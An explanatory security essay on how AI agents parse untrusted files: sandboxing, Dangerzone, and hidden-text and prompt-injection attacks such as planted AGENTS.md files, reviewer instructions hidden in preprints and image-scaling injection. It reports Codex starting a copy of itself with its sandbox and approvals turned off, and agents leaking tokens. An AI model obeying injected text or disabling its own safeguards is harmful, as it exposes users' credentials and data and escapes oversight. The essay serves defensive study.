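People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF. It is the format of llama.cpp, an open-source program written in C and C++. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face has 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7 percent of the total. A GGUF file contains descriptive data, a table of tensors and the weights, but no instructions for rebuilding Python objects.

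llama.cpp's GGUF reader has nevertheless had serious memory errors. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow that could make the reader access memory outside its bounds. The developers fixed it in July 2025, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) reports that the repair "overlooked some areas". In the same function, another overflow could still make the program reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end. Build b8146 fixed this second flaw.

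Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes a third flaw, in which certain tensor dimensions could make llama.cpp miscalculate a tensor's size, overflow its memory and possibly run an attacker's code. The safetensors auditors expected a similar miscalculation in safetensors to cause only a crash, because of Rust's checks.

Removing code execution from a file format and writing a safe reader for it are separate tasks. Rewriting Python's pickle loader in Rust would not stop a pickle file from calling dangerous functions, because function calls are part of the format. GGUF has no such feature, but an attacker may still be able to run code through a bug in its reader.

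GGUF files contain one small program, the chat template, which arranges the conversation into the text that the model reads. llama.cpp runs it in a restricted engine without access to the operating system. Düzgün's scan found five repositories whose templates secretly added instructions to the conversation, some aimed at agents with shell access. Two also had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. GGUF readers ignore extra data there, while the safetensors reader would refuse the file. The five repositories were downloaded 2,428 times in total, possibly by fewer people, before Hugging Face disabled them. Düzgün notes that the template attack also works against safetensors models, because they have chat templates too, usually in a separate file.

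### Models that need their own code

A simple format can't carry custom code, but a model needs code that specifies how to calculate with its weights. For common designs, the user's software already includes this code, but a researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to supply it. On Hugging Face, the researcher can put Python files next to the weights, and the user has to set an option called trust_remote_code to let them run.

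This is safer than pickle because the code is readable and the user has to agree to run it, but attackers can still use it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model that would steal a user's credentials through this option. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and exposed its keys. A second model from the same account contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The company disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the researchers found no other victims.

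Requiring the user's consent to run custom code also depends on software that enforces the requirement correctly. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. The flaws let a malicious repository bypass this safeguard and run code on any machine that loaded it.

When a model fails to load because trust_remote_code is off, an agent may turn the option on to finish its task, and the person responsible may never see the request for consent. The agent's operator can block the option by default and require a person to approve each exception.

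## Isolation with the Rule of 2, Dangerzone and agent sandboxes

An agent that never runs custom model code still has to open documents and pictures, and their parsers will go on having flaws. Browser developers have had this problem for decades, because a browser parses content from strangers on every page it shows. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, have followed a guideline for it since 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lets a piece of code combine at most two of the following:

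- untrustworthy input
- an unsafe programming language
- high privilege

C, C++ and assembly language are unsafe in this sense because they allow memory corruption. The kernel has the most privilege, but a program that runs under a person's ordinary user account also counts as highly privileged, because it can do anything that person can do with their data and accounts. A file reader that an agent starts on a laptop normally runs under such an account, so it has high privilege. Symantec's unpackers had all three properties, since they processed strangers' files with memory-unsafe code in the Windows kernel.

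The rule mainly addresses memory corruption, which was the obvious cause of all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs as of March 2019. Chromium's security team generally rejects any new feature that combines all three properties, so a developer has to remove one. One way is to prove cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company, as Chrome does with its own updates. An agent can rarely do this with an email attachment, so the remaining options are a safer language or lower privilege.

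Chromium still contains code that breaks the rule. Its network code on Windows is in C++, handles data from any website, and does not run in a sandbox by default. The rule has also kept developers from shipping some features, according to another Chromium document.

### Decoders in memory-safe languages

Chromium's developers have replaced some of their riskiest parsers. On Android, a Java checker used to vet incoming JSON before the C++ parser received it. Chromium now uses a Rust parser instead, and permits its use on untrusted data even in the privileged browser process. By late 2025, Google had also replaced Chrome's parsers for PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions. Google allowed Rust libraries into Chromium partly to give developers a simpler way to satisfy the Rule of 2, according to Malwarebytes' *Google to support the use of Rust in Chromium*.

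Google's Wuffs is a small programming language for writing parsers. Its compiler rejects a program unless it can prove that every memory access stays in bounds and that no calculation overflows. The compiler does these checks before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. A Wuffs decoder also can't open files or use the network, because the language has no commands for either. In 2021, its developer, Nigel Tao, measured the Wuffs PNG decoder at 1.22 to 2.75 times the speed of libpng, the usual C library.

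Safe decoders therefore don't have to be slow, but someone has to write them, and they have to open the same odd files as the old ones. Chromium still uses C++ to decode messages between its own processes because that code has to be very fast. Its developers accept the risk there because the messages have a simple structure and are easy to fuzz.

A safe language also doesn't guarantee a safe library. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", which makes them responsible for memory safety in those blocks. Chromium accepts such blocks only if they are small, documented and wrapped in a safe interface. It also doesn't count a Java library as safe if the library uses C++ to do the work, as Android's BitmapFactory does. By the same standard, many Python document loaders are unsafe because they use libraries such as Pillow, which pass the file to C code.

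The rule leaves a gap that matters for agents because it allows a parser in a safe language to run with high privilege, even though such a parser can still have flaws like the one in Unstructured. Lower privilege limits the damage from those flaws too.

### From filtered processes to disposable machines

Common types of sandbox differ in what separates the parser from the rest of the computer. The table lists them roughly from lightest to strongest.

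| Method | What an attacker who controls the parser still has to break | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| separate process with a system-call filter | the kernel, through the calls that the filter allows, or the program that receives the results | an extra process |
| library compiled to WebAssembly | the checks on the library's results, or the compiler that confines it | a modest slowdown |
| container | the kernel, usually through a wider set of calls | usually under a second to start |
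| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then the real one through a strict filter | slower system calls and file access |
| small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | the program that runs the virtual machine, or the host kernel's support for it | about an eighth of a second to start |
| disposable machine in Qubes OS | the hypervisor, which keeps the virtual machines apart | typically several seconds to start, and the memory of a whole operating system |

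BlastDoor and Defender's sandbox are separate processes with restricted rights. Chromium also decodes several common formats in low-privilege processes, which return the result as a message with a fixed structure. Each process takes time to start and uses memory, and on Android this overhead is large enough that Chromium's developers recommend Java for decoding difficult formats.

Mozilla wanted a lighter method for Firefox, which depends on dozens of outside libraries. Using a tool named RLBox, it compiles a C library to WebAssembly, an instruction format designed for running untrusted code in browsers, and then to machine code. The library can then access only its own block of memory. An overflow can still corrupt that block and let an attacker control what the library returns. RLBox therefore marks all returned values as suspect, and the compiler reports an error if Firefox's code uses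 one without checking it. Since version 95, released in December 2021, Firefox has isolated five libraries this way, including its XML parser and its decompressor for web fonts.

All containers on a machine share its Linux kernel. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) points out that the usual container filter blocks only obscure system calls and administrative ones, such as reboot, so a process can still open files and use the kernel's network code. A single process with a strict filter can therefore be better isolated than a container with default settings.

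gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. Its main component, Sentry, intercepts every system call and carries it out in its own code, which is in the memory-safe language Go. Sentry itself isn't allowed to open files, make network connections or start programs. If the parser needs a file, Sentry asks a helper called Gofer, which runs outside the container and checks the request independently. Google uses gVisor to scan Gmail attachments for viruses, among other things.

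These detours take time. In 2019, Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that system calls were 2.2 times slower in gVisor than in an ordinary container, and opening a file was 216 times slower. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling. The slowdown is also small for a parser, which reads one document and then mostly computes.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel has not yet reached the host's. Ordinary virtual machines also imitate many hardware devices, which slows their start and gives an attacker more code to target. Amazon's Firecracker imitates only a handful. Amazon's published limits are 125 milliseconds to start a machine and 5 megabytes of extra memory for running it. For an agent that opens 1,000 attachments overnight, a new machine for each file would add:

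1,000 × 0.125 seconds = 125 seconds

Loading the parser inside each machine adds more time, but a model usually takes longer than an eighth of a second to read one document, so start-up time is a weak argument against isolating each file this way.

Qubes OS is a desktop system that runs applications in separate virtual machines. It can open a suspicious file in a disposable machine and delete the machine afterwards, so an attacker can't stay there and wait for the next file. Containers can be disposable too, and in Park's test of ChatGPT, a fresh container for each document would have kept the injected program away from later uploads.

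### Dangerzone

Journalists have to open documents from strangers, and few of them use Qubes OS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, maintains Dangerzone, a free tool for them that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. Its original developer, Micah Lee, compared it to printing a document and scanning it back in, according to the foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*.

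The conversion has five steps:

1. The user selects a document. The Dangerzone application doesn't open it, as its developers stressed in a talk at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source conference.
2. The application starts a container that has no network access and no folders in common with the user's computer, and passes the document into it.
3. Inside the container, LibreOffice or another converter turns the document into a PDF, if it isn't one already. The container then turns each page of the PDF into pixels.
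4. The container sends the pixels back to the application.
5. The application builds a new PDF from the pixels. If the user wants searchable text, character recognition adds it.

Dangerzone's developers assume that a determined attacker will find a flaw in LibreOffice or another converter and take control of that converter. The application therefore can't trust the container's output, which makes the output format important. The Dangerzone documentation defines the format in a few lines. The output starts with a 4-byte page count. Each page then has a 4-byte width, a 4-byte height and 3 bytes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue.

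An A4 page at 150 pixels per inch is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high, so its data take up:

1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes

The application can check the stream with a few lines of code that reject absurd dimensions and confirm that the pixel data is exactly as long as the dimensions require. An attacker who controls the container can still send false images, but has almost no parsing code to attack.

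Chromium uses a technique it calls normalisation for pictures. A sandboxed process decodes a PNG into raw pixels, and the privileged browser process accepts only the pixels, their dimensions and a short description of the colour format.

**Nested containers.** Until 2024, Dangerzone relied on an ordinary container with extra restrictions. Métaireau and colleagues saw several remaining weaknesses, which version 0.7.0 addressed by adding gVisor:

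| | Version 0.6.1 | Version 0.7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | exposed to the converter | behind gVisor's kernel |
| System-call filter | moderate | strict |
| User's account | present in the container | absent, on systems that support this |
| Container's files | writable | read-only |
| Network | off | off in both containers |

gVisor runs only on Linux, while most Dangerzone users have Windows or macOS. The developers therefore put gVisor inside an ordinary container, which runs on all three systems, and the converter runs in a second container inside gVisor. On Windows and macOS, the outer container itself runs in a Linux virtual machine that belongs to Docker Desktop. Dangerzone's developers had earlier tried to manage virtual machines themselves, but this took too much maintenance across the different systems.

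The security company Include Security audited Dangerzone in December 2023. It reported only three low-risk and seven informational findings, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation called the audit favourable. The audit predates Dangerzone's use of gVisor, so it supports the basic design but can't confirm that the newer sandboxing works as intended.

An isolated converter still needs updates, because an old one is easier to take over. Since version 0.10.0, users can have Dangerzone update its container automatically. The application checks a signature before it downloads and uses a new version, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

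Dangerzone's conversion removes macros, scripts and metadata, as intended, but it also removes working links, form fields and spreadsheet formulas. Character recognition can misread text, and pages of pixels usually take up more space than pages of text. These drawbacks hardly matter to a journalist who wants to read a leaked memo.

They can matter a lot for an agent. A developer could skip the fifth step and give the pictures directly to a model that accepts images, but OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may not reliably extract exact values from scanned files or from tables in images, and recommends uploading a spreadsheet instead. An agent that adds up invoices may therefore need the original numbers. Its developer could have the sandboxed parser return a plain table, with limits on the number of rows and the length of each cell.

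### Where current agents parse files

Dangerzone runs the parser in its own sandbox, separate from the user's accounts and network. OpenAI and Anthropic document sandboxes for the commands and code that an agent runs. A parser may run inside these sandboxes, but some file readers run outside them. The table is based on the two companies' 2026 documentation and, for Codex's image viewer, on the published code.

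| Product and function | Where it parses the file | Network access there | Credentials there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, data analysis in Python | OpenAI's container | no external requests | not specified |
| Codex in the cloud | OpenAI's container | off by default | setup secrets removed before the agent starts |
| Codex on a user's computer, shell commands | operating-system sandbox | off by default | any in files that the settings let it read |
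| Codex on a user's computer, image viewer | the Codex program itself | that of Codex | those of Codex |
| Claude Code, file reader | outside the command sandbox | that of Claude Code | those of the user's account |
| Claude Code, shell commands with the sandbox on | operating-system sandbox | approved sites only | readable by default |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Anthropic's virtual machine | approved sites only | main GitHub token kept outside |

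ChatGPT's data analysis container has limited network access. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that Python code couldn't reach the internet, but package installers could fetch software through OpenAI's internal servers, and a separate tool could download files from certain public addresses. An attacker who took over a parser in the container would have access to the files there but no direct way to send them elsewhere.

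ChatGPT Work, the mode for longer tasks, has much wider access. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a university support page, lists code execution with internet access, a browser, and files that persist between sessions. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the cloud browser keeps cookies so that users stay logged in to websites, but the model can't see passwords entered in its secure form. It is unclear from these descriptions whether a parser in Work could read the cookies. In local mode, Work operates directly on the user's files and applications, as Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* explains, so the limits of the data analysis container don't apply.

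According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a Codex cloud task begins with a setup phase that has network access for installing software and can use stored secrets. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and by default it also cuts off the network. Removing the secrets keeps a malicious file that the agent opens later from stealing them, though the file could still steal any secret that the setup phase had copied into another file.

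On a user's computer, the sandbox restricts the commands that Codex runs, but Codex's image viewer decodes pictures inside the process that calls it, according to a copy of its code on docs.rs (version 0.63.0). The viewer identifies the format from the file's content and shrinks images larger than 2,048 by 768 pixels. It passes on smaller PNGs and JPEGs unchanged after decoding them successfully, and converts other formats to PNG.

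The image viewer handles images from untrusted sources with Codex's privileges. It still satisfies the Rule of 2 because its decoder is written in Rust. The security documentation doesn't cover details like this, but outsiders can check them because Codex's command-line program is open source.

According to Anthropic, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, is off by default and covers only shell commands. The Read tool runs outside it and opens files for the model, including PDFs and PNG, JPEG, GIF and WebP images. For long PDFs, it calls pdftoppm, a program from the C++ library Poppler, to turn pages into images. Anthropic doesn't say where pdftoppm runs, but it is presumably outside the sandbox too, because Read is. If so, it combines untrusted input, an unsafe language and the privileges of the user's account.

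The Read tool rejects spreadsheets, ZIP archives and HEIC photographs, usually with a suggestion to use a shell command or script instead. When the sandbox is on, a command that unpacks a ZIP archive runs inside the sandbox, but the program that renders a long PDF probably runs outside it. Users who turn on the sandbox may not expect this difference.

By default, a command in the command sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files with saved passwords and keys, but it can connect only to approved sites. Users can block access to particular credential files. On Linux, they can also have Claude Code give commands a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential when a command contacts an approved site, so an attacker who controls the parser could steal only the placeholder.

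If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. The missing sandbox could be easy to overlook, like the missing filter on the Pixel 9. Anthropic provides test commands that show whether the restrictions work.

Anthropic also describes how to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which puts the Read tool behind the same boundary. This protects the rest of the computer, but the parser shares the container with the agent's login and everything else the agent can use. Anthropic's cloud sessions reduce this problem for code repositories by keeping the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine and giving the session only a limited credential.

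OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement for developers who build their own agents. *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access all files, credentials and network connections in the environment where it runs. It advises developers to keep credentials for other services outside that environment and to use a broker, a program that adds the credential to approved outgoing requests. The broker prevents a compromised parser from copying the credential, but the parser may still be able to send requests through the broker. A developer can prevent this by running the parser in a separate sandbox with no network access.

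None of the products in the table documents a separate sandbox for each parser. A developer can build one from existing parts. The harness would start a small virtual machine or a gVisor container for each attachment, pass in the file, accept a result in a simple format, and then delete the sandbox. The access tokens would stay in the harness. Type detection and unpacking would also have to happen inside the sandbox to avoid a gap like the one FORCEDENTRY used.

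### Instructions in the extracted text

Chromium warns that a value can be dangerous even after a safe parser has read it. For example, a file path may be well formed and still point outside the intended folder, as in the Unstructured flaw. The program that uses the path has to check it again, and can use a fixed rule to do so.

A document's text has no such rule, so a prompt injection can leave the sandbox with the rest of the text and still influence the model. Dangerzone wouldn't prevent this either, because an instruction visible on the page would still be visible in the new PDF, and a model that reads images could follow it.

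A sandbox around the agent's tools can limit what the model does next. If Codex works offline, for example, an injected instruction can't make its shell commands upload files. But an agent that handles email needs to be able to send messages, and Anthropic warns that any environment with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read.

Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, compared the Rule of 2 with the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. As with the Rule of 2, removing one of the three prevents the worst outcome, here the theft of private data through injected instructions. Choosing which to remove is harder for an email agent than for a browser, because summarising and answering a stranger's email in a private mailbox requires all three. The agent's developer can have a person approve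 each outgoing message, or let the model that reads the email return only a few values of fixed types.

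## Files that show one text to a person and another to a model

A file can mislead an agent even if every parser works as designed and runs in its own sandbox. A person judges a document by the page on the screen, while the model usually receives text that a document loader has extracted from the file. If the two differ, the result is a parser differential in which one of the parsers is a human reader. Android phones once verified one set of contents in an archive and installed another. Similarly, a person may approve one version of a document and an agent may act on a different one.

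Senders of fraudulent email already exploit the difference between what a person sees and what a filter reads. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) examined 386 phishing emails and found that 59 contained legitimate-looking text that the recipient couldn't see, presumably to get past spam filters. Nearly half of the emails put the message in a picture, which a person can read but a text-only filter can't.

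### Where the page and the extracted text differ

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. The colour, size and position of each piece of text affect whether a person can see it, but a text extractor may collect the characters without checking whether they are visible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) sorts the ways of hiding text into formatting, geometry and encoding. Formatting can make text too small or too pale to read, and geometry can put it outside the visible page. Encoding covers characters that look different on the page from what the file stores, or don't appear at all. Text can also be in metadata or comments that many viewers don't show by default.

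Much hidden text is legitimate. Scanned pages often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and pictures in documents can have descriptions for blind readers. A loader that dropped all invisible text would lose these too.

Office documents can also show a person and a model different content without any hidden text. The standard for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files has more than 5,000 pages, and extractors implement only parts of it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet with a total of 1,000,000 in one cell. The cell's number format displays amounts in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Companies often use such formats, normally with a note that the figures are in thousands. If the note is missing, a manager may approve a budget of $1,000, while an agent whose loader ignores the format works with $1,000,000.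 A prompt injection detector can't catch this because the file contains no instruction.

PowerPoint slides have a similar problem with the order of text. The standard doesn't define a reading order for the text boxes on a slide, so each extractor has its own rule. Moving the boxes slightly can change the order in which the model receives their text, even though the slide looks the same.

### Tests of document loaders and assistants

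*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 techniques for manipulating Word, HTML and PDF files against five popular document loaders. It focuses on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Some techniques inject text that a person can't see, and others keep visible text from reaching the model intact.

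The attacks succeeded in 74.4 percent of 357 scenarios that tested the loaders alone. Success here presumably means that the loader's output contained the attacker's version of the text, regardless of what a model would do with it. The researchers also tested six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants, and reported high success rates.

A newer study by Li tested how Office documents affect the answers of current products. Li first placed marked text in many locations within Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and recorded which marks appeared in the output of ten widely used extractors. In 31 kinds of location, the output of at least one extractor differed from what Office shows. In 19 of these, an extractor returned text that a person can't see, and in the other 12 it left out visible text.

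Li then built five attacks and tested them on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Antigravity). An attack counted as successful if the product's answer used the attacker's version without mentioning the discrepancy. Every product failed at least one test, and Gemini failed all five. The number-format attack misled every product except one coding agent at least nine times out of ten.

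The two studies can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse, because they used different formats, techniques and definitions of success. Li's definition is stricter because it requires the final answer to be wrong, not just the extracted text. The results show that the leading products still had the problem in late 2026.

Li's attacks assume that nobody compares the model's answer with the document. That assumption is plausible when one person checks a file and a colleague, or an agent, later acts on it. A user who has just read the budget would probably notice an answer that is a thousand times too large.

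### Instructions to reviewers in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI systems in 17 preprints by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were a few sentences at most, in white or extremely small type, and asked, for example, for only a positive review.

The hidden instructions could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to a language model, which many conferences forbid. One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice for this reason, calling it a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Another author, at KAIST, a South Korean university, called it inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, declared it misconduct to submit such instructions to influence a review.

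The newspaper did not establish that the instructions had changed any reviews, but they could have. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite experiments in which hidden text altered the scores, decisions and written comments that language models produced for papers. According to Li, some job applicants use the same method, hiding text in their résumés that only the screening software reads.

### The planted AGENTS.md file

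On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that used a file named AGENTS.md and didn't need hidden text. Developers keep this file in a project folder to tell coding agents, for example, how to run the tests. Codex reads the file when it starts and follows it. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September it has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

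Forever Security's software for monitoring AI agents stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was running. Nobody knew how the file had got there. It was 13 kilobytes long, or roughly 2,000 words, and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the request to install the package near the end. The length and dull tone seem to have mattered, because agents refuse a short request to install the package, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026).

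The researchers then tested the attack on their own machines. The evidence from the customer's computer is much more limited than the evidence from these tests:

| | Customer's computer | Codex test | Claude Code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | the attacker's | the attacker's | the researchers' own CLAUDE.md |
| Attacker's aim | install a malicious package | install a malicious package | obtain the user's login token |
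| Result | the agent tried, but the monitoring software blocked it | code ran in more than 90 percent of attempts | the agent gave up the token in about half of attempts |

In most of the Codex tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opens a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex also changed settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in unrelated projects would run the attacker's command again.

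During the test, Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval requests turned off. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the file contained instructions to do this, while KIberblick quotes Forever Security as saying the setting came from the model itself. In either case, the sandbox gave little protection because the agent could start a program outside it.

Claude Code was much harder to fool, according to the researchers. It normally asks the user before making the change requested in the researchers' file, and it often refuses. When it did make the change, it sent its later requests to the researchers' server, along with the token that keeps the user logged in.

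The researchers also showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried their demonstration page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files by default without asking and show only a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The file may have reached the customer's computer this way, but there is no evidence that it did. The user also has to start an agent in that folder. Forever Security says about half of its customers do so, but outsiders can't check that figure, and the company has a product to sell.

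### What the agents' makers replied

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response to the research from OpenAI or Anthropic by 2 November. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that both companies advise users to start agents in the project's own folder. Forever Security itself wrote, "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because the agents did what their makers designed them to do.

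Vendors have dismissed similar reports. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* criticises Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI because a user who approves a folder also approves every later change to its files. Mindgard, a security company, reported this to three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. NVIDIA described another attack, in which a compromised software library writes a malicious AGENTS.md. According to a summary on daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that this was not significantly riskier than any other compromised library.

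OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a library, which can already run code on the developer's machine, but not for a file in the Downloads folder. A text file from a website can't run anything unless an agent acts on it, so operating systems don't prompt for approval as they would for a downloaded program.

A file can also create a parser differential when its text is the same for everyone, if the browser and the operating system treat it as harmless text but the agent treats it as configuration. Other programming tools also load files automatically. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that a code editor processes when the user opens a project folder. Security scanners did not detect it for several days.

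Agent makers could reduce the danger without giving up instruction files. Browsers usually label the files they download, and an agent could refuse to take instructions from a file with such a label. It could also ask for approval again whenever an instruction file has been added or changed since the user approved the folder. Neither measure would help if the user approved a long file without reading it to the end.

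### Giving the model a picture of the page

A seemingly simple remedy for hidden text is to convert each page to an image, as Dangerzone does, and have the model read the image. The image leaves out any text that is outside the page, in metadata or beneath another object. An image of the budget spreadsheet would also show the model $1,000, the same figure the manager sees.

Li estimates that extracting text is about a hundred times cheaper than rendering a document and having a model read the pictures. Pictures also lose the structure of tables, and the numbers a model misreads in them may do more harm than the rare malicious file.

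Some text that people can't see remains when a page is rendered as an image. White text on a white page disappears, but very pale grey text still has different pixel values from the background, and a program may be able to read it. Microsoft Office and LibreOffice can also display the same file differently, so a service that renders with LibreOffice may not give the model the page that the user saw in Word.

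Many systems shrink large images to save computation before passing them to a model, so the model may receive a different picture from the one a person sees. Shrinking combines several pixels into one, and the common methods give some pixels more weight than others. In August 2025, Trail of Bits showed that an attacker can prepare an image that looks harmless at full size but contains readable instructions after shrinking.

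The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and its command-line agent. In one demonstration, the agent sent a user's calendar data to the researchers. The researchers had configured it to use its tools without asking for approval, which made the attack much easier. An attacker has to match the image to the product's resizing method, but can identify that method by testing the product.

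Trail of Bits recommended that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product has to shrink them, it recommended showing the user the result. The user can then see the same image the model receives, provided that they look at the preview. A size limit is better for an agent that processes images overnight, when no user is there to look.

### Comparing the text with the page

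A service can compare the extracted text with the rendered page and treat text that appears in only one of them as suspicious. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a detector for text that a model would receive but a person wouldn't see. The detector found the hidden instructions in all 26 test files that its developers had made (16 PDFs and 10 web pages). The test covered many hiding methods but few documents.

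A check for hidden text has to happen before the loader discards the layout. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that most prompt injection filters receive only the extracted text, which no longer shows that a sentence was invisible. One such filter, PromptGuard, missed many attacks in their tests. Their own detector uses both the text and the structure of the PDF. On 973 files with hidden instructions and 973 similar harmless ones, it classified 95.9 percent correctly.

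The 4.1 percent error rate is still high for everyday use. If it were the same for harmless files, a service that processes 1,000 harmless PDFs would get about 41 false alarms. The test files were also generated one-page documents, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian state that their results don't show broad robustness on real documents.

Li's defence, Prism, passes the model only what a person would see in an Office document. For most documents, it works this out without rendering, by applying the standard's rules for visibility and number formats directly to the file, which takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the standard doesn't specify what a person would see, Prism renders the document with several programs and compares the results. Li reports that Prism also works against attack texts it hadn't been tested on, but it covers only Office files.

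After detecting a mismatch, the service must still decide what to do with it. Deleting all invisible text would remove picture descriptions and speaker notes that a user may want in a summary. The service could instead label the text as hidden and tell the user about it, though a model may still follow a labeled instruction.

### Instructions in plain sight

None of these remedies affects an instruction that anyone can read on the page. The planted AGENTS.md file was plain text, so a picture of it would have contained the same request. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which malicious instructions in software projects' README files made agents send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85 percent of cases. People can overlook such instructions even when they are fully visible, for example as an extra step in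 a long installation guide.

People delegate documents to agents because they don't want to read them. The visible page protects users only if they look at it, and someone who asks an agent to summarise 200 attachments is unlikely to open them.

Instructions can be dangerous even when their writers meant no harm. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of 8,265 text files that large companies and defence contractors publish on their websites for AI systems. The researchers found references to unregistered software packages or web domains in 120 of them. They registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when a computer ran them. The first report arrived within an hour. An attacker could have registered the same names without altering the companies' websites.

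## Proposals to give a model's input a grammar

A program that follows the LangSec method rejects bad input before acting on it. An agent can't do this with a malicious instruction in plain English, because a grammar for English accepts harmful and harmless sentences alike. "Send the invoice to our accountant" and "Send the invoice to our competitor" have the same structure. The same sentence can also be harmless in the user's request and harmful in a stranger's attachment, but a recogniser must accept it in both places or reject it in both, because the string is the same.

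A language model fits the definition of a parser because it reads a sequence of tokens and, when it writes a tool call, builds a structure that the harness can use. But it has no step that checks the input against a grammar before acting on it. The tokeniser accepts any text, and the same computation reads the document and chooses the next action.

In *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, Alata and Gimenez apply grammars to simpler languages. They study commands with a blank for outside input, such as a directory search with a blank for a user name. The developer intends the blank to hold a certain kind of expression, here a single word. The command is safe if every input that produces a valid command is of that kind. The directory search is therefore unsafe if an input with an extra bracket can add a second search condition.

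The prompt "Summarise this email", followed by a blank for the email, passes this test but is still vulnerable, because the developer intends the blank to hold text and every injected instruction is text. Alata and Gimenez acknowledge that formal language theory doesn't model meaning. They assume that an attacker who changes a command's meaning must also change its structure. That assumption is reasonable for database queries but not for English.

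Researchers have therefore tried instead to define a formal language for the prompt's layout, the model's output, or the values that one model passes to another.

### Marking instructions and data inside the prompt

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes to counter prompt injection by having an application give the model its instructions and its data as two separate inputs, just as a prepared statement gives a database a command and its data separately. The paper compares prompt injection to an attack on early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. Callers could imitate the tone with a toy whistle and phone for free, until the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel.

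A model still reads a single sequence, so StruQ has to join the two inputs safely. It does this in three steps:

1. Reserved tokens mark where the instructions, the data and the answer begin.
2. A filter deletes anything in the data that could turn into one of these tokens. It repeats this until nothing changes, because a deletion can join two fragments into a new marker.
3. Training teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the first part. About half of the training examples are ordinary. Most of the others have an extra instruction in the data, which the correct answer ignores.

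The first two steps define a small formal language for the prompt's outer layout, and ordinary code enforces it. An attacker who controls the data can imitate a marker but can't produce a real one. Only the third step depends on what the model has learned.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama and Mistral. The most effective handwritten attack succeeded in 96 percent of cases against the unprotected models, while no handwritten attack succeeded in more than 2 percent of cases with StruQ. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Automatically optimised attack texts still succeeded against the protected Llama model in up to 58 percent of cases.

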